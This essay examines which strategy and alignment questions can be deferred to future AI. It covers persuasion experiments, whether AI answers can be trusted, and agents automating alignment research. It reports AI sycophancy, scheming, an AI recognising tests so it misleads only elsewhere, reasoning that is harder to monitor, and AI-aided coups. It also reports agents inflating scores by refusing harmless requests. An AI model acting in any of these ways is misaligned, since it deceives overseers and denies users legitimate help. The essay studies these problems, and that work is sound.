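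The weakness of the mixed plan is that the team has to design the study without the AI's advice. If they ask the wrong questions for two years, a better analysis won't repair the data, and they may have to start again. They can reduce this risk by measuring more than they currently need and by freezing blood samples for tests that don't exist yet. The plan is most attractive when the follow-up is long and the design is fairly standard. With a two-month follow-up, the team would lose little by waiting for a better design.

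The plan works because the follow-up comes before most of the thinking, but a treaty needs much of the thinking done first. If negotiators need four years and cannot begin until researchers have worked out what the treaty should require, leaving that research to AI in year five delays the treaty until at least year nine. Diplomats could build contacts and train staff in the earlier years, but they could not settle the terms.

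## Which questions come due before the help arrives?

To find out whether a question can wait, a researcher can add up how long the answer would take if she deferred it and compare the total with the time left. Let A be the time until AI help arrives, C the work AI can speed up (in years at today's pace), k the factor by which AI speeds it up, L the incompressible time that follows, and D the time until people need the answer. As far as time goes, deferring is safe only if

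A + C/k + L ≤ D

Suppose a question would take ten years of work at today's pace but has to be settled within five. AI help is two years away and will make the work 20 times faster, so the research will then take half a year. If a year of negotiation has to follow, the total is 3.5 years and the question can wait for the help. If the negotiation takes three years, the total is 5.5 years, half a year too late.

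Faster AI would hardly help in the second case. Even if it did the ten years of work in an instant, the negotiators would finish on the last possible day. The negotiators have to start by the end of year two, just as the help arrives, so people have to do practically all the research without it. But a team that starts today will have done only a fifth of the work by then, so a question that fails the test may still be impossible to answer in time. Meeting the deadline would take five times as many researchers (assuming the work divides that neatly), a rougher answer, or negotiations that begin before the research is complete.

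A is the time until the people who need the help can use it, which may be long after a developer releases the model. When MacAskill and Moorhouse published *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* in March 2025, civil servants doing sensitive work in the United States or Britain could not easily use the most powerful models available to the public. A ministry that took 18 months to approve a new model would use up all the spare time in the first case.

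D can also shrink, because faster technological progress would bring new dangers sooner, along with new help. For example, a weapon might be ten years away at today's pace. If help arrives in two years and technology then advances ten times as fast, the remaining eight years of progress take 0.8 years, and the weapon arrives after 2.8 years. Researchers and negotiators who need 3.5 years, as in the first case, will be too late, although they seemed to have more than six years to spare. This affects deadlines that depend on technology, but not those fixed by a calendar, such as elections.

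### Trouble that comes before the help

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some problems besides alignment will need attention before an aligned superintelligence exists. They are replying to the sceptic who would leave everything but alignment to it. For example, during a period of rapid AI progress, a small group might use AI of intermediate ability to take complete control of a country or an AI company. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come before the danger of AI taking over by itself, because an AI has an easier task when it helps people who already hold some power.

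If such a group succeeded, a later superintelligence might not restore the balance of power even if it were perfectly aligned, because the group would control it. The sceptic's argument leaves out this outcome.

Vaintrob and her co-authors are less certain about the timing. They leave open how far the risk of a coup calls for major precautions during the early period, and they see little reason to work directly on coups that only much stronger AI would make possible. But they think guarding against nearer-term coups may be important, so the disagreement is mostly about how soon AI could make a coup much easier. The case for deferral depends on whether AI becomes good at working out how to prevent a coup before it makes one much easier, and neither side has a measurement that would settle this.

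Damage to public reasoning could also come early. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, an effect that lasted a couple of months. That result was beneficial, but a propagandist would want the same ability to change settled beliefs. The opposite danger is that people become so wary of AI arguments that they reject the sound ones too, in which case excellent advice could go unused even if it arrived in time.

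They expect AI to improve reasoning overall, but they worry that it could disrupt public debate before anyone can use AI to govern such disruption well.

### Rules that governments are writing now

Sometimes the best chance to influence a problem comes long before the problem does. MacAskill and Moorhouse gave the example of autonomous weapons. The norms and laws that governments set now could affect how far countries later build up drone armies. Governments made a decision on these weapons in November 2026.

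Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without anyone approving the strike (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). Governments have discussed such weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that already has protocols on mines and blinding lasers (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). On 21 November the treaty's members agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons. A group of government experts will recommend whether it should be legally binding (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). About 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them (Reuters, *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*). The treaty's 128 members decide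 by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

Leaving the research behind these rules to AI would fail the deadline test. The experts have until late 2028, and Vaintrob and her co-authors' central guess is that AI won't be a large help with strategy until more than two years after that. Even if the help came at the early end of their range, the experts would have only about fifteen months for both the research and the bargaining, and their previous round of work took three years.

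That round ended in September 2026, when the group agreed on the elements of a possible instrument. A few days later its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, described the work at a meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. He said that over 30 days of formal meetings, the group had drawn on working papers from governments and observers, and on contributions from the Red Cross, other organisations and academics, but he named no particular study.

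Even so, some of the questions the group had to settle were research questions. It needed a description of autonomous weapons that would still fit in later decades, and an account of how a person keeps control of a weapon that picks its own targets. ThePrint reported that in March the draft called for "context appropriate human judgment and control". The agreed elements also require control and human judgement, and specify how people are to exercise them. A researcher who had worked out beforehand what such control involves could have offered the delegates wording while they were still choosing it.

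But better research might not have changed much. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had made far-reaching changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Russia's delegate said his government saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, and claimed that autonomous weapons had big advantages under humanitarian law. Researchers could gather evidence on whether the weapons spare civilians, but a government that wants the weapons has a reason to stay unconvinced. A question with an early deadline is therefore worth answering now only if somebody is willing to act on the answer.

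The deadline in these talks has also moved. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted states to conclude a binding agreement by the end of 2026, so researchers now have two more years to influence one. But extending the talks does not slow the spread of the weapons. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that, according to activists, armed forces in a few places have already used drones that can strike targets independently, although not yet widely. Humanitarian groups want rules before the weapons become too common to regulate easily, which could happen before 2028.

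Space law is on a similar schedule. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on the use of outer space by about 2027, and noted that the last significant one had stayed effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years. According to the United Nations' *Outer Space*, a UN working group on mining and other uses of space resources reported in April 2026 that it was aiming for consensus by 2027. The predicted date has held up well so far, but the group is drafting "initial recommended principles", which are much less than a treaty. Even so, if the central guess is right, AI help with strategy would come more than three years too late to help with those principles.

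The 60 years are also weaker evidence of a lasting precedent than they seem. In a March 2026 lecture covered by Daily Tribune's *UN official tackles space law challenges at UP* (2026), a UN official named Hoffman described Luxembourg's 2017 law on space resources as its interpretation of the treaty's ban on states appropriating celestial bodies. She also listed the United States, Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Brazil among the countries making their own laws on space resources. The treaty's text has not changed, but governments have begun to interpret it for themselves as commercial activity in space has grown. They might do the same with principles agreed in 2027 once there is a great deal to gain.

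MacAskill and Moorhouse think a clear rule would still help. If grabbing resources for exclusive use plainly broke international law, other countries would be more likely to step in while they were still strong enough.

They also suggest an agreement that would push a deadline back. Governments could promise not to send probes to settle other star systems, at least for now or without wide approval. This would give people time to use superintelligence to decide how to govern settlement. Diplomats would need to negotiate the promise before anyone launched a probe, but the much harder question of who should get which stars could wait.

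Some early rules leave room for later research. In November 2026 the International Telecommunication Union, which manages radio frequencies worldwide, adopted its first resolution on lunar exploration. The resolution calls for further technical studies of communication between systems on the Moon's surface and in lunar orbit, according to *ITU adopts first-ever resolution on spectrum use for lunar exploration* in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Engineers can do those studies later, with whatever AI help they have by then.

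### Bargains before anyone has won

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the United States and China racing to build superintelligence, knowing that the winner could control everything. Before the outcome is known, each could promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it won. A country might value a guaranteed 20% of all power and resources more than a 20% chance of having all of them.

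On average, the two options give the country the same share. The guarantee is better if the first fifth is worth more to the country than each of the other four. This is plausible if superintelligence makes the world enormously rich, because a fifth might then buy nearly everything the country's people want, while losing the race might leave them with nothing.

Suppose, for illustration, that the value of a share is its square root, so that having everything is worth 1. A guaranteed fifth is worth about 0.45, but a one-in-five chance of everything is worth only 0.2. A rival with the remaining 80% chance of winning would also gain from a guaranteed split, since a guaranteed 80% is worth about 0.89 and an 80% chance of everything is worth 0.8. Under this assumption, a country whose chance of winning is p will accept any guaranteed share larger than p².

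| Leader's chance of winning | Smallest share the leader would accept | Smallest share the rival would accept | Share left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 80% | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| 95% | 90.25% | 0.25% | 9.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | None |

As the likely winner becomes clearer, the competitors have less to bargain over, and once the race ends, the winner has nothing to gain by sharing.

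The bargain can fail even while the race is close. If each country believes it has an 80% chance of winning, each will demand at least 64%, and no division can give both that much. A government that values the last fifth as much as the first gains nothing from a guaranteed share, and one that mainly wants to dominate its rival may prefer to gamble on winning.

Enforcement is harder still. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible is very difficult, and suggest that AI could help, for instance with automated systems that enforce a treaty. But the countries need to make the promise while the outcome is uncertain, and the technology to hold the winner to it may arrive only when the outcome is nearly settled. So researchers need to work now on how to make the promise binding with the means available today.

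MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the same reasoning within a country. Almost everyone in the United States might agree today that no small group should be able to take complete control of the government. Once people can see that they stand to gain great power from AI, they will do more to keep it, and by then it may be too late to limit their power.

The talks on autonomous weapons may already have reached this stage. The states that opposed binding rules are big arms producers, and the United States and Russia are also leading developers of AI weapons, so they can expect an advantage if there are no limits. They may also have opposed the rules for other reasons, such as doubting that their rivals would comply.

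Vaintrob and her co-authors would mostly postpone work on long-lasting deals, such as how to divide up galaxies, because they expect these deals to come after the early period, when people will have much better advice. That makes sense for the details, but it is a weaker reason to postpone a general promise to share, because by then the parties may know who is ahead.

### Five clusters of timely questions

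Vaintrob and her co-authors look for questions by asking what decisions people will face in the next few years and what they will need to know to decide well. They suggest imagining that an intelligence explosion (a period of very fast progress in which AI improves AI) began a year ago and has gone badly wrong, then asking what people would wish they had understood earlier. They group the questions they suggest into five clusters.

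| Cluster | A question from it |
|---|---|
| Understanding the early period | Which technologies and which groups will early AI systems speed up most? |
| Preparing for early challenges | Which essential parts of society's checks and balances will AI weaken, and how can people adapt them? |
| Looking ahead | Which early actions will be hard to reverse? |
| Exploring the levers available | How far can people influence the order in which AI's effects arrive? |
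| Clarifying foundational questions | How do current AI systems reason and behave? |

The question about checks and balances has an especially clear deadline, because if people wait to see which safeguards fail, the institutions that could have repaired those safeguards may already have lost their power.

The foundational questions don't inform decisions as directly, but the three authors give them high priority because better concepts would help with all the others. One foundational question is how beings of vastly different abilities can live together in a healthy way. The answer may not matter until much later, but the question may still be timely because answering it could require new theory and a lot of serial time. In the deadline test, such work counts towards L, and a large L can make even a distant deadline urgent.

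They limit how far ahead they look, and call this limit a "foresight horizon". They suggest looking from the end of the early period to roughly when the world economy has grown a hundredfold. They doubt that people can, in practice, work out what to do today by reasoning backwards from a good outcome in the far future, because the reasoning has to cross several eras, each very different from the present and with a vast range of options. Even a chain of only five steps, each with an independent 70% chance of being right, would have about a 17% chance of being entirely right.

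MacAskill and Moorhouse reason backwards from the far future in part of their case for space rules. They argue that the first settlers of a star system could probably defend it against later arrivals and so might keep it indefinitely, which makes it important to have rules before anyone leaves. The argument has fairly few steps, but nobody can test its claim about defence today. They propose a clause in a new space treaty that would allow missions beyond the Solar System only with broad international consent. They think negotiators might accept it without much objection because few people in space law pay attention to the issue. The argument is too uncertain to justify spending years designing a government for the galaxy, but it can justify a precaution that takes so little effort.

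## Which questions could future AI not be trusted to answer?

A question can pass the deadline test and still be a poor choice to leave to AI. Suppose an AI system produces a new theory of ethics in 2031, long before anyone has to act on it. The people who deferred the question gain only if they can tell whether the theory is correct or merely convincing. No proof or trial can show that it is correct, so they would have to read the arguments and decide whether they believed them.

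Future AI would be hard to trust on three kinds of questions. The first is questions whose answers nobody can check against a result or a proof, including much of ethics and philosophy. The second is questions in which the AI or its developer has a stake, such as whether AI systems have moral rights. The third is whether a particular AI can be trusted, which that AI's own answer cannot settle.

### Telling a right answer from a convincing one

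*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that the simplest check, having people read an answer and approve it, is enough. The paper reports four preregistered experiments covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people.

In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes. The team compared the changes in these participants' ratings with the changes among participants who had chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political.

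| Human persuaders | Change they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from an earlier persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations, but they did not become significantly more persuasive. The AI lost its lead only when the team limited it to the debaters' length and pace, with replies of about 50 words every minute and a half instead of nearly 300 words at once.

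The number of claims seems to explain most of the advantage. The AI normally made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, and about 12 when the team slowed it down. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones. The share of claims that were false had almost no relation to their sense that their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with participants feeling that they had learned a lot.

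These were survey participants in a short chat, and a specialist who spends a month on a paper should do better. But knowing more about the issue helped only a little. AI's lead over the human persuaders was 5.4 points among better-informed participants and 7.0 among the less informed. Time helped more, as the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the team contacted participants again five to ten months later. But the human persuaders' effect had faded too, so people had probably forgotten the arguments rather than found mistakes in them.

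Training can make approval an even weaker check. Developers partly train AI systems on human judgements of their answers, which can teach the systems to tell people what they want to hear (sycophancy). Such a system may tell a philosopher that her theory is sound even if it is not. She can examine any consideration it says she missed, but if it names none, she cannot tell whether she missed any.

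### Answers that nobody can check

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, has long worried that AI will become good at science and technology well before it becomes good at philosophy. In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* he compared this to the image generators of the time, which made excellent landscapes but drew hands with four or six fingers. Some of the likely causes apply to philosophy too, since good examples are scarce and make up little of the training data. But hands are easier to fix, because anyone can spot a sixth finger and developers can photograph more hands. There is no such quick test for good philosophy, and it is slow to produce. Dai later noted that AI had become much better at drawing hands, as one would expect where feedback is easy.

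A commenter asked why AI would not become skilled at philosophy by default, through training on the existing literature and on human evaluations. The commenter expected people to notice if AI was bad at philosophy, just as they would not employ an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics. The commenter added that other fields have the same difficulty, since an economic policy can look good and be bad. Dai replied that people can probably recover from bad economic policies, but he feared that they would have no defence against bad philosophical arguments from AI systems optimised for persuasion. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues give this fear some support, although they tested policy arguments. The experiments also weaken the comparison with mathematics, because that comparison assumes that people can recognise poor reasoning.

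Dai's main concern is metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how to tell good philosophy from bad. If people understood this well enough, they might build an AI that could separate good arguments from merely persuasive ones. In a comment on his essay *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), Dai pointed out that metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem. He argued that if people have made little progress on it by the time AI reaches human level, AI probably won't be able to help much.

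Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, saw no reason to believe this. If metaphilosophy is too hard for AI, that will be true whether or not people work on it now. If it isn't, an AI that accepts correction from its overseers could help them, which should make the problem easier than it is today. Shah thought AI might even narrow the gap between technology and philosophy, because humans are only just capable of philosophy and there may be more room to improve on them. He called his intuitions about this fragile and probably wrong.

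The disagreement depends largely on whether good reasoning carries over from subjects with checkable answers to subjects without them. Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, thinks it may. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, he argues that people already know many things they cannot verify, such as that no leprechaun appeared in his bedroom two minutes ago and then vanished. He also argues that evolution never selected people for philosophical insight, which came along with general intelligence, and that the same could happen with AI. He gives about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions. He rates current models below doctoral students in philosophy but above most undergraduates.

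He describes two plans for doing better. In one, philosophers grade AI systems on how well they reason, whatever their conclusions, and developers use the grades to build systems that reason better than the philosophers. Those systems then grade the next generation, and so on. The plan requires every grader to recognise better philosophy than it could produce. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed him for Forethought's podcast, doubted that this repeated self-evaluation would work well enough.

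The other plan comes from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would build several superintelligent systems that reason in different ways, some giving more weight to intuitions and others to simplicity. They would test the systems on checkable questions in subjects such as mathematics and forecasting, then ask the best performers about philosophy. Developers would be less likely to choose a system for its eloquence, because they could check its answers against the facts. But two systems could make equally good forecasts and still disagree about whether it is wrong to kill animals for food. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that in ethics, reaching the right answer may depend on starting with the right intuitions.

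He would also look for agreement among different systems. The value of that agreement depends on how independent the systems are. Suppose three systems each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time. A unanimous answer is right about 98% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but only 80% of the time, the same as a single system, if all three learned the same mistakes from the same books.

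Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, expects advanced AI to become capable of good philosophy eventually. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, he worries more that AI may not be disposed to do philosophy in the way people would endorse on reflection. Some ethical questions may have no objectively correct answer. If so, it matters whose way of thinking the AI extends to new cases. Ethics also never gets feedback from events, whereas forecasting does.

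Carlsmith would still consider leaving some philosophical issues, such as policy on settling space, until AI can help people work out how to handle them. He considers manipulation more urgent. How to distinguish persuasion from manipulation is a philosophical question, and the AI systems that help with the deferred work will already be in a position to manipulate the people they work with. People therefore need at least part of the answer before AI starts helping.

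Some academic philosophers are more enthusiastic. Clay and Ontiveros argue that AI could affect philosophy as much as the invention of writing did and will probably speed up progress significantly. In August 2026, Leiter Reports' *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers* quoted the philosopher Dan Kaufman on colleagues who are embracing AI in their research, and on their many sympathisers. Their enthusiasm is weak evidence that philosophy done with AI is good, because people would also find an AI helpful if it were persuasive but wrong.

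### When the AI or its developer has a stake

A government may want to know whether AI systems can suffer, how far the law should limit their use, or who should control the most powerful ones. The companies that build AI would gain from some answers and lose from others. A company that sells AI labour could lose much of its business if a court ruled that its systems had a right to refuse work. The systems would also have a stake if they have interests. Even if they don't, what they write about themselves depends on training that the company designed.

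In his interview with Forethought, Adelstein discussed the possibility that digital minds will vastly outnumber people. If those minds deserved political rights, ordinary democratic principles might imply handing important decisions over to AI. An AI's opinion about its own moral status could then affect who governs.

Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers could also influence debates by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Developers could do this even if everyone had equal access to the models. They can already restrict a model in one field, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and AI research.

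This interest is hard to remove by design. Dai observed that if AI systems answer to the companies that make them, those companies gain tremendous power, which could corrupt them. If the systems answer to their users instead, competition pushes developers to satisfy even risky demands.

Consulting AI systems from rival companies helps when the companies' interests differ, since one developer's AI has no obvious reason to hide the faults of another's. It helps much less when the whole industry might profit from the same answer, as with whether the law should limit AI in general.

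### Asking an AI whether to trust it

An investor learns nothing by asking an adviser whether he is honest, because an honest man and a swindler would both say yes. The rule for updating probabilities gives the same result for an AI:

odds after the answer = odds before × P(yes, if trustworthy) / P(yes, if untrustworthy)

If both kinds of AI would certainly answer yes, the fraction is 1, so someone who thought there was a 70% chance that the AI was trustworthy should still think so after hearing a yes.

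A modest answer doesn't help much either. In a comment under Carlsmith's essay, a commenter identifying itself as a version of Anthropic's AI system Claude says it cannot tell whether its philosophical thinking is human-like or only looks human-like. This seems candid, but a system trained on approval might have learned that readers like candour. Readers also cannot tell from the comment whether an AI wrote it.

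People can rely on a second AI to check the first only if they have other grounds for trusting the second. They might trust an older, weaker system that has a long record of reliable work and isn't capable enough to carry out an elaborate deception. It could examine far more of the stronger system's output than people can. This works best on crisp tasks, where finding a mistake is easier than avoiding one. On fuzzy tasks, the weaker system might be as easy to persuade as the participants in the conversation experiments.

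Another way out of the circle is to mix problems whose answers people already know into the AI's ordinary work, without marking them. If the AI would mislead people on 5% of problems, the chance that it would mislead them on none of 60 test problems is 0.95^60, or about 5%. A clean record on 60 problems is therefore good evidence that the true rate is lower. But this holds only if the AI cannot recognise the tests and the tests resemble the questions people care about. An AI that recognised the tests could answer them all honestly and mislead people about everything else. Philosophy also has few agreed answers to use as tests.

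Outsiders can also test how an AI behaves when it could gain by cheating, or study its internal workings. They can also inspect the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. In September 2026, however, OpenAI said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor. If the same happens with later models, inspectors will have to rely more on behaviour, which a capable system can adjust when it detects a test.

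People can use an AI for some tasks before they trust it completely. Carlsmith notes that it takes no subtle philosophy to see that an AI should not kill people, escape from its developer's control or lie about its motives. He suggests first building systems that avoid this plainly dangerous behaviour, then using them to work out how to build systems that people could trust with finer judgements. People still need evidence from outside the system at each stage.

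Good philosophy and obedience may also conflict. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* argues that because philosophers have not settled what values are, a philosophically competent AI should be uncertain about it too, and should give some weight to views on which following human intentions is not always right. Such an AI could not be completely committed to following human intentions. An AI without these doubts might be a safer assistant, but it would be a worse authority on ethics.

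### Human researchers make mistakes too

None of this shows that people would do better without AI, and it is unfair to hold AI to a standard that no human researcher meets. Philosophers have disagreed about many of these questions for centuries, so many philosophers must be wrong. Bentham's Bulldog thinks AI will probably come closer to the truth than humans, even if it never reaches it. He expects superintelligence to be free of some common biases, such as neglecting the size of a problem because it is hard to picture. In the persuasion experiments, some AI models made more accurate claims on average than the human persuaders, although others were far less accurate.

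On questions nobody can check, this reply is strongest when people treat AI as one more source of arguments, take time to consider them and can reverse their decisions. It is weaker if a few AI systems replace many philosophers who disagree with each other. People who read those philosophers see objections to every view, whereas one mistake in a widely used AI could appear in every answer. AI would then do more harm than the philosophers at the same error rate, especially if people acted on its answer in a way they could not undo.

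The reply also has some force on the moral status of AI, because people are not neutral on that question either. Anyone who benefits from cheap AI labour has a reason to hope that AI has no rights. Courts hear witnesses who have an interest in a case but do not let them decide it, and people could treat an AI's arguments about its own status the same way.

The fact that human inspectors make mistakes does little to settle whether a particular AI is trustworthy. It is a reason to improve the inspection, but no reason to believe the AI being inspected. Inspectors' mistakes are also mostly accidental, and a deceptive AI could learn to exploit them.

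However, distrust of AI is not enough to make a question worth answering now. In his exchange with Dai, Shah noted that several of the dangers Dai described would exist without AI. For example, if considering a certain question could corrupt someone's values, it could do so whether an AI raised the question or the person thought of it alone. And if people cannot recognise the right answer to an ethical question, they will have the same trouble when a human philosopher answers it this year. In such cases, the argument for working now on how to judge answers, as Dai proposes, is stronger than the argument for trying to produce the answers early.

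## Can alignment research itself be left to AI?

MacAskill and Moorhouse's sceptic would defer nearly every question except alignment. Some alignment researchers would defer much of alignment too. They plan to build an AI system just good enough at alignment research, then have it work out how to align its more capable successors.

### A system just good enough to help

Jan Leike proposed this plan in 2022, while at OpenAI. He called the system a "minimum viable product" for alignment, a business term for the simplest version of a product that is worth using. OpenAI adopted the idea in July 2023. A new "Superalignment" team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever had four years to build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher of roughly human ability and use it to solve the rest of the problem, according to AXRP's podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

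Two more proposals followed in 2025. In February, Joshua Clymer asked how people might safely "pass the buck" to AI, and in April, Carlsmith published an essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?* In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, drew on all three proposals to sketch a typical plan, which they then criticised. The plan has five steps.

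1. People build an AI system that can do experimental alignment work, such as writing code and designing tests. They confirm that it is not scheming, which means secretly and strategically pursuing a goal of its own.
2. Many copies of this system work with human researchers on how to align the next, slightly more capable system.
3. Together they produce a safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next system is not scheming.
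4. If the estimate is good enough, the developer puts the next system to use, and it joins the research on its own successor.
5. AI systems do a larger share of the work in each generation, until they outperform people at every relevant task and the handover takes place.

The plan relies on each AI system being only a little more capable than the last, because the earlier system may then be able to do the research needed to align the later one.

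Carlsmith argues that using AI for alignment research is at least as promising as having people solve the whole problem themselves. An AI that matches the best human alignment researchers should be no harder to align than a superintelligence, so if people could align a superintelligence unaided, they could also align this AI and then have its help. The plan might also succeed where people alone would fail. He adds that everyone assumes AI will do much of the work of making AI more capable. If alignment research still depended on a small number of people at that point, they would probably run out of time.

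A developer might build a good automated researcher but give it too little computing power or time to finish the work before more dangerous systems arrive. Carlsmith therefore still wants developers to be able to slow down.

Small failures could also add up over the generations. For example, if each new system had a 95% chance of being as well aligned as its assessment claims, the chance of this holding for ten systems in a row would be 0.95^10, or about 60%. Supporters of the plan hope that each system will instead make the next one safer. If the risk of failure started at 5% and halved with every generation, the chance of getting through all ten would be about 90%.

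*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, expresses fair confidence that such a self-improving sequence is possible, though it may be very hard to start. It favours handing over to systems only slightly above the minimum ability needed, since weaker systems are easier to check and less likely to scheme. These systems might still work more than 30 times as fast as people, doing at least two and a half years of thinking in a month. The post puts the chance that AI could manage the risks at more than 90%, given a good start and about a month's lead over other dangers, but adds a question mark to the figure. It also warns that a rushed handover "poses huge risks" and that more time would be much better.

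People could leave most alignment research to AI without a handover. Carlsmith points out that they could keep reviewing the work as AI systems produced it, and step in only when they saw a problem. The value of this review would depend on what people can judge.

### Research that people can test

Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it.

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example in alignment |
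|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | By whether a score improves | Making a model flatter its users less often |
| "Normal science" | By experiments, predictions and proofs | Testing whether a weak model's supervision can bring out a stronger model's abilities |
| Conceptual research | By thinking and arguing about it | Working out which dangers a safety plan has to cover |

Carlsmith counts even a great conceptual advance like Einstein's theory of relativity as normal science, because physicists could check its mathematics and its predictions. A question can also become testable over time. Some claims about deceptive AI were pure theory until researchers had models capable enough to test them on.

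Carlsmith expects AI to do experimental alignment research about as well as it does biology or physics. In some ways alignment should be easier, because researchers can look inside a model, change it and repeat an experiment at the speed of a computer. He is much less confident about conceptual research, where people have often failed to agree on what is right.

He hopes AI systems will do a huge amount of experimental work to find out how people can judge the conceptual work. For example, developers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data. Physicists from other fields, who could not judge such results unaided, would then try to recover them with the AI's help. If one way of questioning the AI led them to the right results more often than another, that would teach researchers something about supervising work they cannot follow. Researchers could also plant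 subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see which methods help readers find them, or have an AI forecast events that happened after its training data ended.

In each of these experiments, somebody knows the answer. Researchers would still have to assume that a method that works there also works where nobody knows the answer. Carlsmith admits that the experiments are hardest to run in the fields most like conceptual alignment research. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build the first good automated researcher without major conceptual advances. But he accepts that showing that it is safe is partly a conceptual task, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one judgement of the risk.

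He is somewhat reassured that companies face similar problems elsewhere. A firm that wants AI to find cancer treatments also needs to tell good research from bad, so a lot of money is likely to go into learning how. But the lessons from biology might come too late to help alignment research. A biologist who trusts a bad result can also usually try again, which may not be possible after a mistake about whether a powerful AI is safe.

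### What agents have achieved so far

Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026) reports the most direct test of the plan's early stages. They did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic and built their agents on Anthropic's models.

The researchers chose ten ways in which AI models misbehave: sycophancy, deception, power seeking, hallucination, social bias, violating privacy, hiding uncertainty, exploiting flaws in a reward, giving in to disguised harmful requests, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents had a survey of earlier research and were asked to improve a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). An agent would propose a training method, write a short paper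 about it, train the model for about half an hour on one graphics processor and receive a score. The agents saw each other's results and built on them. They were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or train on the test questions.

The score for each benchmark, or standard test, was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

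A model that improved from 0.6 to 0.7 would have closed a quarter of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks, so a method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall, however well it does on the rest.

The team also ran checks that the agents could not prepare for, including a hidden benchmark for each failure and an audit with Petri, a tool in which one AI invents scenarios and talks to the model to provoke bad behaviour. The team also applied the methods to models up to 4.7 times as large.

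For all ten failures, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, and the selected methods also worked on the larger models. Scores on the Petri audits improved in almost every case, but by very different amounts. On a scale where 1 is best and 10 is worst, the score for obeying hidden instructions fell from 8.7 to 2.1, while deception fell only from 7.5 to about 5.7. For sycophancy, the best method closed 26% of the gap on the main benchmarks.

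Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the failures. These researchers had up to eight hours for each idea, and their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The team implemented each idea and scored it the same way. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get there. If all five agents ran throughout, the model fees came to about $130, excluding graphics processors. Paying a person for the full eight hours would have cost $1,200.

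The team does not treat this as a direct comparison. Only the agents could revise their methods after seeing a score. Their result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflated it. For deception, the best human idea and the agents' best method both centred on training the model to say under pressure what it says without pressure. The agents' advantage may therefore have come from making many attempts rather than from having better ideas. This distinction matters less for deciding what to defer, because AI labour makes it easy to make many attempts.

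Starting the agents from a human idea did not help either. Thirty runs that began with one did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. But people had already made an important decision in both groups by choosing what to measure.

That decision mattered a great deal. When the team scored agents on only one benchmark for hidden instructions, their best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed only 2% on a second benchmark and made the model worse on a third (−12%). The team repeated the test with disguised harmful requests and again found almost no benefit on the benchmarks the agents had not worked on. How well a method carries over depends on which benchmark the agents work on, and the team found this hard to predict.

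Agents could also raise their scores by making a model less useful. In a week-long run on a 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring version got 48 points but refused too many harmless requests. The best version that passed the team's checks got about 22. The team had expected this shortcut and set up a test for it, without which the less useful version would have ranked first.

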